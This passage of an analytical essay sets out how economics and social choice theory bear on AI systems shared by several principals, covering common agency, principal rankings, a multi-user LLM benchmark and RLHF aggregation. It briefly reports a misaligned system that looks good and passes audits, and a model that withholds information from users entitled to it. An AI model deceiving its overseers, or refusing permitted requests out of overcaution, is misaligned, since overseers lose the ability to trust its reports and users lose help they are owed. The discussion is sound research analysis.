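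Sourbut and colleagues checked their results on randomly generated games. Raising any of the four measures raised the principals' average welfare, and in games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than ability. They also found alignment much easier than ability to estimate from observed behaviour. These experiments didn't involve trained AI systems, so the paper covers the problem with theorems but provides little evidence about real agents. The model also requires one agent for each principal, so it doesn't cover the original case of two firms that share an agent.

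### Earlier work on several principals

Sourbut and colleagues write that they know of no previous work that investigated the general requirements for high principal welfare. They name strategic delegation and competing mechanisms as two older literatures that come close.

Strategic delegation means choosing an agent, or an agent's incentives, to influence how rivals behave. John Vickers showed in 1985 that the owner of a firm can earn more by hiring a manager who cares about something besides profit. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell the same product at a price of 15 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 5 units, the price is 5, and each owner earns 25. If one owner instead makes her manager value output for its own sake, the manager produces more, the rival cuts back, and with the right incentive the owner's profit rises to about 28. But the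 other owner has the same temptation, and when both choose their managers' incentives this way, each firm produces 6 units, the price falls to 3, and each owner earns only 18.

Economists therefore knew four decades ago that several principals can all lose through the way their agents interact. They also knew that a principal may want a misaligned agent, a possibility the delegation-game paper leaves out. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that they don't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. They take the agents' aims as given, and those aims may be wrong by accident. Their theory suits a company whose AI system turned out more aggressive than intended, whereas Vickers's suits one that made its system aggressive on purpose.

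In models of competing mechanisms, several principals each offer rules to the same agents. Takuro Yamashita showed in 2010 that with three or more agents, a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, including some good for the principals and some poor. His result doesn't identify the properties of agents that would make a good outcome likely.

The claim of novelty seems right if "general" is read strictly. Economists had studied the welfare of several principals in particular markets and had described what equilibria can look like. Sourbut and colleagues added a way to relate that welfare to the alignment and ability of whatever agents the principals have. They built it largely from existing parts. Their measure of collective capability adapts the price of anarchy, a 1999 idea from computer science that compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium. The parts existed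 for years before anyone combined them for AI, as one would expect of a problem that lies between fields. In the other side's favor, combining them required no new kind of mathematics.

### Christiano's objection and Critch's answer

Neglected work is only worth doing if it would help. Paul Christiano questioned the argument on this point in the comments on Critch's essay. He wanted to understand why anyone would consider multi-principal work much more important than aligning single systems, even before considering neglect.

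The usual case for alignment is that AI systems may pursue things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people, and that developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to cause this. Christiano asked which step of this argument Critch rejected. He agreed that many important problems would remain after alignment, but he thought people already had some obvious ways to approach them. Aligned systems could, for example, help people negotiate and draft agreements. If society became too complicated to follow, they could help people understand it and act in their own interests. Building such systems is again the problem of aligning one system with one person.

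Christiano also doubted that computational social choice was the right remedy for weak institutions. He thought it would be better to improve laws and other institutions directly, which probably wouldn't look like AI research, or to make AI relatively better at the tasks that help guide society. He ranked both among the most valuable things to do, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do them.

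Another commenter replied that it was too early to know whether AI requires special institutions. For instance, if experiments showed that learning agents tend to coordinate in harmful ways, regulators might need a rule that nobody would have thought of otherwise. Christiano agreed that a firm conclusion would be premature, but he still found it striking that Critch saw such a large gap in value between computational social choice and the other areas.

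Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful and loyal assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might speed up its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, meaning they would be transparent and outsiders could recognise them as fair and beneficial. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing and whom they favoured. He thought the largest single source of existential risk from AI was problems other than individual misalignment.

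The mathematics of delegation games supports part of this answer by showing that perfectly aligned agents can produce a terrible outcome for their principals. But Christiano's proposal is in effect a way to raise collective capability, since agents that help people reach agreements could avoid the bad equilibria. The theorem does not show whether such help would be a by-product of making AI more capable or would need its own research programme.

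In a later exchange between the two, Critch argued that very large technology companies already try hard to make their systems do what the companies want, so an additional person concerned about existential risk would achieve more by working on problems with several agents and stakeholders. He didn't want existing alignment researchers, Christiano included, to switch.

Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, that fields are hard to scale up quickly, and that fast progress in AI might leave no time to catch up. He also doubted that commercial incentives would be strong enough, because customers and company boards may be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that appears to do a good job and passes its audits. If he is right about incentives, alignment could be neglected too, despite the companies' efforts, and Critch's case for sending the next researcher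 elsewhere would have to rest on the importance of multi-principal problems.

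## What economics has proved about several principals sharing one agent

Common agency, an economic model older than delegation games, fits two firms sharing one agent. In it, several principals each try to influence the same agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) distinguishes two kinds. In delegated common agency, the principals choose to share an agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. Such agents and brokers handled about an eighth of all sales in the 1972 American census of wholesale trade. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already has the power to make a decision that affects others, who then try to steer it. A company that pays both state and federal taxes is an example. The two firms' purchasing agent is a delegated case.

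The model applies only if the principals act separately. Shareholders often disagree about what a company should do, but they have a procedure for setting managers' pay jointly, so Bernheim and Whinston treat them as one principal. Two competitors may have no such procedure, and competition law may forbid them to set one up.

### How the two firms would bid

*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models a setting in which each principal offers the agent a menu listing a payment for every possible action. The agent takes the action that earns it the most after its own costs, and each principal pays what it offered for that action. The principals know one another's values, and no payment can be negative.

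If the purchasing agent cares only about money and the firms' values are in the same currency, the following menus form an equilibrium in which the agent buys Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 offers | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Firm 2 offers | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent would receive | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Firm 1 would keep | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Firm 2 would keep | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Firm 1 can't do better. Firm 2's menu lets the agent earn 5 by choosing Y, so firm 1 can get X or Z only by bringing the agent's total for that option up to 5. That costs firm 1 5 for X, which it values at 10, or 2 for Z, which it values at 7. It keeps 5 either way, and nothing if the agent chooses Y. Firm 2 can't do better either, because firm 1's menu lets the agent earn 5 by choosing X. Firm 2 would have to pay 5 for Y, which it values at 8, or 3 for Z, which it values at 6, so it keeps 3 either way.

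The agent has no reason to deviate either, since it earns 5 from every offer. In equilibrium it breaks such a tie in favour of the option with the highest total value. Bernheim and Whinston regard the tie as an artefact of treating money as infinitely divisible. If there were a smallest coin, one of the firms could break the tie by adding it to the payment for Z.

Bernheim and Whinston call menus like these truthful. In a truthful menu, the differences between a firm's payments match the differences between its values, except where a payment would fall below zero. Firm 1, for example, values X at 3 more than Z and offers 3 more for it. "Truthful" describes only the offers, since nobody reports anything to a designer. Bernheim and Whinston prove that an equilibrium in truthful menus always exists and that in any such equilibrium the agent picks the efficient action, which is the one with the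 highest total value after subtracting the agent's own costs.

With two principals and an agent that has no preferences of its own, the truthful equilibrium also determines everyone's payoff. Each firm pays what its presence costs the other. If firm 1 weren't there, firm 2 would get Y, worth 8, instead of Z, worth 6, so firm 1 pays 2. If firm 2 weren't there, firm 1 would get X, worth 10, instead of Z, worth 7, so firm 2 pays 3. The Groves–Clarke mechanism, a scheme for public decisions under which honest reporting is always a participant's best choice, leads to the same payments, but here the firms arrive at them without a designer.

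If the two firms merged, the combined company would also choose Z, but it would pay the purchasing agent nothing, because the agent doesn't mind which offer it buys. The 5 that the agent keeps is therefore an agency rent caused by the conflict between the firms. Unlike the gold miner's rent, it doesn't come from hidden effort, since the firms see everything the agent does. Both rents depend on the rule that no payment can be negative.

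The agent's rent grows as the conflict between the firms gets sharper. If firm 1 valued X at 12 instead of 10, the agent would still buy Z and firm 1 would still keep 5, but firm 2's share would fall from 3 to 1 and the agent's would rise from 5 to 7. Estimates of agency losses based on cases with one principal leave out this cost of conflict.

### Inefficient equilibria and efficient collusion

The firms may also settle into an equilibrium that is bad for both. Suppose they see the purchase as a contest between X and Y, so each offers 8 for its favourite and nothing for anything else. The agent buys X. Firm 1 keeps 2, firm 2 gets nothing, and the agent keeps 8, for a total of 10 instead of the 13 that Z would produce. Neither firm can gain by bidding for Z on its own, because it would have to pay at least 8 for something worth 7 or 6 to it. Bernheim and Whinston describe the same pattern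 in an auction for a two-part project, where each bidder bids only for the whole because the other does.

They give two reasons for expecting truthful menus anyway. First, whatever the other principals offer, a principal's best replies always include a truthful menu, so it loses nothing by using one. Second, if the principals can talk beforehand, even without making binding promises, groups of them will abandon any equilibrium whose payoffs differ from those of a truthful one. Two firms stuck with X would only have to talk to see that they could keep 5 and 3 instead of 2 and 0. This second argument is convincing for two firms that can easily talk, but less so for thousands of customers who share a model and don't know of one another.

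"Efficient" also means efficient only for the principals and the agent. Bernheim and Whinston point out that competitors who hire the same marketing agent may collude without ever agreeing to. Suppose each firm pays the agent a commission equal to its whole margin, say $4 on a product that costs $6 to make and sells for $10. The agent then spreads its marketing effort to maximise the firms' combined profit, as a cartel would, and the firms can recover the commissions through fixed fees. A shared AI marketing agent on commission could produce the same result, so solving the multi-principal problem for the firms could make things worse for everyone else.

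The result also doesn't guarantee principals equal treatment, because the agent gives more weight to the values of those who can reward it more cheaply. In the example of the two firms, the agent buys Y once a dollar spent by firm 2 is worth more than 3.5 times as much to it as a dollar spent by firm 1. The choice is still Pareto-optimal, as it was when an engineer rescaled one agent's payoffs in the delegation game. *Common Agency and Coordination*, by Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, extends the efficiency result to cases where the parties can't transfer value one for one, and uses it to model lobbying over taxes.

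### When the principals can't see the agent's work

So far the firms have been able to pay for the action itself, but often they can see only its results. If a purchasing agent returns with a bad offer, the firms may not be able to tell whether it searched lazily or was unlucky. For an AI service, the hidden effort might be the computing power that its provider spends on each search.

Bernheim and Whinston analyse this case in *Common Agency*. They observe that each principal can make an offer that cancels the others' offers and replaces them with a combined scheme of its own. In equilibrium, therefore, no principal can want to change the combined scheme, so the principals' combined payments must be the cheapest way to get the agent to do whatever it ends up doing.

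When principals act separately, the agent may take the wrong action. If they could get the best action by cooperating, at no more than it would cost if they could observe what the agent does, they can also get it by acting separately. Otherwise, acting separately generally adds to the loss already caused by not observing the agent's action.

*Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*, a 1997 article by Avinash Dixit, takes up a practical form of this problem. Public bodies often answer to several principals, which may help to explain why their incentives are weaker than those of private firms. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of university lecture notes, gives a simple version of the mathematics. An agent does a separate task for each principal, and every principal can reward or penalise it for the results of any task. The agent dislikes risk, and luck affects the results.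 If a unit of output is worth *p* to the principal who benefits from it, the agent's total bonus for that unit is

*s* = *p* / (1 + *nαvk*),

where *n* is the number of principals acting separately, *α* is the agent's aversion to risk, *v* is the variance of the luck, and *k* is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant or expensive. Principals who act together set the bonus with *n* = 1. Since *n* and *α* appear only as a product, four separate principals weaken the bonus exactly as much as one principal would if the agent were four times as averse to risk.

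Suppose that *αvk* is 0.5 and a unit of output is worth $1. The equations then give these bonuses per unit.

| Principals acting separately | Bonus from the one who benefits | Deduction by each of the others | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 cents | none | 67 cents |
| 2 | 75 cents | 25 cents | 50 cents |
| 4 | 83 cents | 17 cents | 33 cents |

Effort is proportional to the last column, so four separate principals get half as much effort as one. Effort falls because each principal uses deductions to discourage work on the others' tasks, since an agent that works less will accept a lower fixed fee. The principal who benefits from a task raises its own bonus in response, but not by enough to offset the deductions.

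One remedy in the model is to prevent each principal from making payments depend on another's results. The deductions then disappear and the bonus returns to 67 cents, however many principals there are. According to the lecture notes, it is hard to keep information separate in this way, especially in politics. It may be easier in software, where a provider can keep each customer's results in a separate account. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a different remedy, a form of contingent monitoring that could lead separate principals to coordinate their incentives. It works only if the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as the agent gets richer.

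Both the problem and that second remedy depend on risk aversion, which a language model may not have in any useful sense. If *α* is zero, the agent gets the full *p* whatever the number of principals. A provider that serves many thousands of customers may be close to this case, since good and bad luck largely cancel out across them. The halving of effort in the example is therefore a poor guide to AI agents unless someone shows that they have something equivalent to risk aversion.

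A limit on penalties also distorts what principals offer. In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort model interest groups that reward a policy-maker for working to get a reform adopted. With no restriction on payments, the lobbying is efficient, but only because the policy-maker compensates a group that the reform hurts. When the groups' payments can't be negative, the policy-maker keeps a rent, as the gold miner did, and the groups' offers stop reflecting what the reform is worth to them. This case seems to be the relevant one for an AI agent with no money of its own, since it can't compensate anyone.

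### Why the revelation principle fails

The revelation principle lets a single designer drop every option the agent wouldn't use. With several principals, an unused option can matter.

In the two-firm example, the agent has no private information, so a single designer would need only one offer, a payment for buying Z. Suppose each firm also cuts its menu to its offer for Z, which is 2 from firm 1 and 3 from firm 2. The equilibrium then disappears, because firm 2 could withdraw its offer and the agent would still buy Z for firm 1's 2, leaving firm 2 with 6 instead of 3. The agent never takes up firm 1's offer of 5 for X, but without that offer firm 2 has no reason to contribute.

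Asking the agent only for its type also leaves out information that a principal may need. An agent with two principals knows what each has offered, and firm 1 may want its payments to depend on firm 2's offer. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters showed in 1999 that a version of the revelation principle still holds if agents can report on the other principals' rules too. But firm 1's rule may depend on firm 2's, which may depend on firm 1's, so the reports need a language that can describe rules about rules without end. Epstein and Peters proved that such a language exists, but their proof gives a designer little practical help.

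In 2002, David Martimort and Lars Stole suggested a more usable replacement for the revelation principle. A principal who shares an agent with others can replace any scheme of messages with a menu and let the agent choose from it. Theorists can therefore study only menus without missing any equilibria. This is still less convenient than the revelation principle, because they have to decide which unused options each menu contains, and different options can support different outcomes. *Intrinsic common agency screening games* (2018) starts from the simplification that the agent cares only about the sum of the principals' payments, so one can study the combined contract before asking who contributes what.

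Bergemann, Koh and Morris's result for AI agents applies to a single designer, so two firms that separately write rules for the same agent can't rely on it.

### Payments, rewards and instructions

Common agency requires that the principals can offer the agent something it wants. This assumption is reasonable if the agent is a company that runs an AI purchasing service. If both firms could pay that company for a favourable choice, the menus above would describe its incentives fairly well. Whether the assumption is reasonable for the AI model itself depends on how the principals exert their influence.

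Many of Bernheim and Whinston's hidden-action results don't require the agent to maximise anything. They assume only that we can list which combined payments lead to which actions, and Bernheim and Whinston note that the "choice" could come from an organisation whose behaviour no maximising model describes. A trained model might qualify, but it would have to respond only to the sum of what the principals offer, because the proofs rely on each principal being able to cancel the others' offers.

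Rewards in training can meet this condition. If engineers train an agent on the sum of two firms' scores, either firm can offset the other's score. Instructions in a prompt can't be added like this, so if one firm writes "buy X" and the other writes "buy Y", neither can be sure of cancelling the other's message. The theorems therefore fit firms that train an agent together better than firms that only give it instructions.

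A firm also pays nothing to tell an agent "this is extremely urgent." In a menu auction, a firm that exaggerates how much it wants X may have to pay the exaggerated price for it, which keeps its offers in line with its values. If urgent wording changes what the agent does, the firm that writes most forcefully gets the most influence, and the efficiency theorem gives no reason to expect a good result.

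### Principals in ranks

Common agency models also treat the principals as unranked and have them make their offers simultaneously, whereas AI companies usually rank them. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, ranks Anthropic, operators and users in that order of trust, but says that the order isn't strict and that operators can't override some of users' entitlements.

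Ranking the principals makes the agent's decision easier and removes the bidding, but the outcome then doesn't depend on how much each principal cares. If firm 1 ranks above firm 2, the agent buys X and earns no rent. Firm 1 gets 10 and firm 2 gets nothing, so the total is 3 lower than with Z. Compared with bidding, firm 1 is better off and firm 2 is worse off. LaCroix treats this kind of result as a separate source of misalignment, since a system can perform well and be transparent while it pursues one group's goals at another's expense.

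The firms could still reach Z by bargaining. Switching from X to Z lowers firm 1's payoff by 3 and raises firm 2's by 6, so any payment between 3 and 6 from firm 2 to firm 1 leaves both better off, and none of it goes to the agent. The firms could therefore do better under a ranking with easy bargaining than under bidding. However, customers who use a company's chatbot normally have no way to buy a change in its instructions.

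Rankings of this kind also apply to roles, and several people can hold the same role. If both firms are users, a rule that puts operators above users doesn't help the agent choose between them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual chat format has a single slot for the user. Developers who want a model to serve several people typically put everyone's messages in that slot with names attached.

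### Language models with several users

Yang and colleagues tested how well 26 language models handle several users at once, in what they describe as the first systematic study of the subject. They wrote three kinds of workplace scenario and gave each invented staff member a role, a temperament and a level of authority from 1 to 10.

In the scenario closest to the two firms' problem, users give instructions that may conflict. A chief executive might tell the model to halt work on a new product while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates on a personal blog. The model must list the instructions it accepts and then carry them out in a single response. The researchers decided the right answer in advance from the users' authority and the company's overall goals. They scored the list, penalising both accepting a bad instruction and refusing a good one, and checked the response against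 simple requirements such as a word limit.

In a second scenario, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, from users who aren't entitled to it, some of whom falsely claim permission. Its privacy score measures how well it avoids leaks, and its utility score how well it serves entitled users. In the third, it arranges a meeting among people who reveal their availability gradually. Four models' results, in per cent, show the range.

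| | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which instructions to accept | 89.0 | 96.9 | 69.5 | 83.1 |
| Carrying them out, users agree | 94.2 | 94.2 | 92.4 | 86 |
| Carrying them out, users conflict | 91.2 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 62 |
| Privacy | 98.1 | 99.9 | 97.0 | 88.8 |
| Utility | 92.9 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 85.1 |
| Meetings arranged | 80.1 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 47.6 |

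The most informative comparison is between users who agree and users who conflict, because both cases involve several users. Conflict lowered accuracy for nearly every model, by 3 points for GLM-5.3 and by 24 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of the drop may come from the extra work of refusing something, which the cases without conflict don't require.

Newer models weren't always better at choosing which instructions to follow. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, GPT-5.4 scored 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9. Yang and colleagues gave no credit for badly formatted answers, so some low scores may reflect formatting more than judgement. Still, the best models now pick the right instructions almost every time when told whose authority counts.

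Models do less well when they have to protect one user from another over a long conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but its low utility score shows that it often withheld information from people who were entitled to it, a failure that counting leaks alone would not detect.

The scenarios are artificial, and another language model played the users in the access and meeting tests. Paid human raters gave a sample of those cases an average plausibility rating of 4.18 out of 5. Yang and colleagues ran matched single-principal tests on only four models, so the scores don't show in general how much of the difficulty comes from having several principals rather than from the tasks themselves.

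The larger limitation is that Yang and colleagues decide in advance how much weight each user's interests get, which is what the two firms disagree about. They write the problem as maximising a weighted sum of those interests within certain rules. An agent that knew the firms' values would choose Z if the weights were equal and X if firm 1 had absolute priority. The experiment tests whether a model follows the weights it is given, and the researchers leave more general ways of combining preferences to future work. They also say that the hierarchy of authority in their test shouldn't be taken as a recommendation, because ranking people by seniority could entrench existing inequalities of power.

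### How far common agency covers the problem

Economists call the multi-principal problem common agency, and since 1986 they have had a model of exactly the situation the two firms are in. They have proved conditions under which the shared agent chooses well and described what the firms lose through their conflict.

The theory covers trained systems much less well. The efficiency theorem should apply reasonably well to a company that sells an AI service and wants money, and parts of the hidden-action theory may apply to a model trained on the sum of several principals' rewards. Neither fits a model that reads conflicting instructions and follows a published ranking, which is how most people now share one. Yang and colleagues' experiments don't fill this gap, because their users make no payments and the researchers chose the ranking. A direct test would let users with known, conflicting values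 reward the same model separately, and check whether the model chose the option with the highest total value and whether the users' rewards reflected what they wanted.

How many people are working on the problem is a separate question from what has been proved. Anyone can still use a theorem from 1986, but there may be nobody now working out which parts of it apply to AI.

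## What social choice has proved about combining principals' preferences

Most people who share an AI system can't pay it to favour them, but they can tell its developers what they prefer. Social choice theorists have proved limits on any rule for combining these stated preferences. Their theorems apply quite directly to language models, because developers train them on people's votes between possible answers.

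### Arrow's theorem and the limits of rankings

Suppose three people share an assistant. From best to worst, one ranks its options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other rules run into trouble too. His theorem covers rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. For any finite group of at least two people, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

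- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- No single person's preferences always become the group's.

A developer who works from rankings must therefore give up one of these conditions or limit the rankings that people may submit. The theorem doesn't show how often a given rule will fail, or that all rules are equally bad. Many rules violate the second condition, which theorists call independence. One of them is the Borda count, in which each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

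Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule can use only rankings, which don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. The two firms that share a purchasing agent rank the offers X, Z, Y and Y, Z, X, so a Borda count gives every offer 2 points. The rankings and the tie would be the same if Z were worth only 1 to each firm instead of 7 and 6, although Z would then be a poor compromise.

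### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Offering people gambles can show how much they care. Given its values, firm 1 would be equally happy with Z for certain or with a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Y. For firm 2, Z is as good as a 75% chance of Y and a 25% chance of X. Both firms therefore prefer Z to a coin toss between X and Y, which can't be inferred from their rankings alone.

John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a group using this information must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if three conditions hold: each member, and the group as a whole, compares gambles by expected utility; they all use the same probabilities; and the group prefers one gamble to another whenever every member does. Critch and Russell (2017) restate the result for a machine with several principals in *Servant of Many Masters*. If the principals have the same beliefs, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises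 a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

The theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be. If firm 1 has weight *w* and firm 2 has weight 1 − *w*, the purchasing agent buys Z when *w* is between 2/9 and 2/3, X when it is higher, and Y when it is lower. More data about the firms' choices wouldn't show which weights to use because, as in the delegation games, rescaling a firm's values leaves its preferences unchanged.

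### Gibbard, Satterthwaite and reasons to lie

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 asked when people would report their preferences honestly. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, when people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one person's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

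A system that uses any other rule of this kind will therefore sometimes give somebody a reason to lie. That person may not know enough about the others to benefit from lying, and the theorem doesn't measure how much harm a lie would do.

Honesty is easier to secure when each person has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it. Suppose five users share an assistant and want answers of 50, 80, 100, 200 and 500 words. If the developer uses the average, 186 words, the last user can get exactly 500 by claiming to want 2,070. If the developer uses the median, the answer has 100 words however much the last user exaggerates. Charging people for their influence can also discourage exaggeration, as in the auctions for a shared agent, but it requires a way to collect payments.

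### Human feedback as an election

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it, human annotators rank several possible answers from a model. Developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

A reward model usually rests on the assumption that each answer *y* has a score *r*(*y*) and that an annotator prefers *y* to another answer *z* with probability

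e^*r*(*y*) / (e^*r*(*y*) + e^*r*(*z*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. The formula gives each answer only one score, so it treats disagreement between annotators as noise. If annotators actually want different things, fitting the scores combines their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting scores rank the answers by Borda count. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate against the others matches its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count on a different scale.

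Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Their points are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the three who rank A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| From the two who rank B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

A would beat both B and C by three votes to two, but B has the highest Borda count. A reward model fitted to these annotators' comparisons would predict that 58% of them prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A to B.

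B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank A last. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrow majority. The usual criticism of the Borda count is that it rewards bland answers.

How developers process the data can change the winner. Some reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A now comes first, with two wins to B's one and C's none. In this case, a step that an engineer might see as removing noise decides which group of annotators gets its favourite.

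The three annotators who prefer A can also win by lying. If they report the order A, C, B, the totals become 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. A would still win if only two of them lied. No annotator has changed the order of A and B, but the group's order has reversed because C moved. The lie works because the Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) gives a similar example with two groups, in which one group gains by misreporting and the training result gets worse by the developer's own measure.

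Whoever chooses which answers to compare also influences the result. A beats B without C, but if C is a clumsier version of B, adding it makes B win. This is a practical problem because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. It works if annotators' preferences change little between similar answers, and developers have to specify what "similar" means.

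### From the theorem to real reward models

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, equally frequent pairings and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models calculate all their scores with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 proof that sharing parameters in this way can violate even Arrow's unanimity condition, which the Borda count satisfies. The reward model can score one answer above another that every annotator prefers, because the parameters that best fit the other comparisons get this one wrong. The proof uses a linear reward model, and later work extends it to more complex ones.

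Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how mixing two aims in real feedback affects reward models. They trained language-model-based reward models on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, using each half separately and then both together. The models then scored a safe and a harmful response to prompts designed to trick chatbots. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

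They also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, not a single score. The range is wide where the two aims conflict. Judging answers by the low end of the range reduced preferences for harmful responses to 13.4% in the better version, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Most of this literature lacks results for trained systems like these, but the conflict here was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people.

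Comparisons also don't record how strongly annotators feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money.

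### Newer methods for disagreement and strategic feedback

In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should use social choice theory to decide which people provide feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it. Researchers in computational social choice had held regular workshops since 2006, but Conitzer and colleagues saw little work connecting the field to modern AI systems. They also said the theory would have to be extended to handle problems raised by training AI. Researchers have since produced several results that extend it in this way.

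*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the trained system. It shows that a single strategic annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

With *k* annotators, a training method that never rewards lying can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare, which is 20% with five annotators and 1% with a hundred. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies a version of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. By that theorem, the method must either follow one annotator, whose favourite option may be worthless to everyone else, or choose between two fixed options that may be worthless to nearly everyone.

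Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that tolerates a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of an answer and takes the median for every feature, much like the word counts above. It also allows for errors in these estimates by choosing a policy that does well under the least favourable plausible values. The gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per annotator. If there are *d* features, the shortfall from the best policy is at most roughly

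√(*d*/*k*) + *ck*√(*d*/*n*),

where *c* depends on how well the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour. Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. If their number doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The guarantee also requires that the system can adjust each feature independently. This is often unrealistic, since an answer usually can't become much more thorough without becoming longer. The gap between the 1/*k* limit and this result is therefore due partly to this assumption about the available choices and partly to a better method.

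Other researchers ask how much welfare is lost when annotators are honest but reveal only comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and coauthors for annotators who value each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The parameter *η* measures how reliably annotators' choices follow their values. At *η* = 10, an annotator who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it about 73% of the time. The loss is measured by the worst-case ratio of the best possible average welfare to the average welfare achieved.

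When *η* is large, this ratio is at least about *η* for standard training without its usual penalty for changing the model too much. No method that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a ratio much below *η*/2. More reliable annotators make the worst case worse, because an annotator who always picks their preferred answer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the *η*/2 limit. It drops the single score and looks for a policy that would get at least half the votes head-to-head against any other policy. It would choose A for the five annotators above, and it would choose at random when majority preferences go in a circle. Even the best possible guarantee is weak, though, so collecting better information may be more useful. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild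 conditions, to identify how preferences vary across the population.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a method for a designer who already knows people's preferences. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, the designer can limit the harm to any person or group and calculate which policy has the highest total welfare within that limit. The paper applies the method to real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, language-model responses and trolley dilemmas about whom to save. In the example of the two firms, requiring that each receive at least 5 would exclude X and Y and leave Z. The method shows the consequences of a limit, but the designer still has to choose the limit.

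*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as a way to avoid the need for a common target. It also cites a related paper by its authors that claims fair alignment with several stakeholders is impossible in a single system. A pluralistic system can present several reasonable views, adopt the view that a user chooses, or vary its answers in proportion to opinion in a population. This works well for questions that people can ask separately, but the two firms can't use it because they must share one purchase.

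### Negotiable reinforcement learning and its forerunners

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the Borda theorem to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and count several independent rediscoveries before Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to human feedback. Negotiable reinforcement learning is another case where alignment researchers may have reinvented earlier work.

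Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, wanted to make it easier for rivals, such as two countries, to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones. He considered principals who disagree about facts as well as goals, which Harsanyi's theorem excludes. Each principal knows what the other believes, and talking hasn't changed either one's mind. Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy must then choose each action to maximise

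*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

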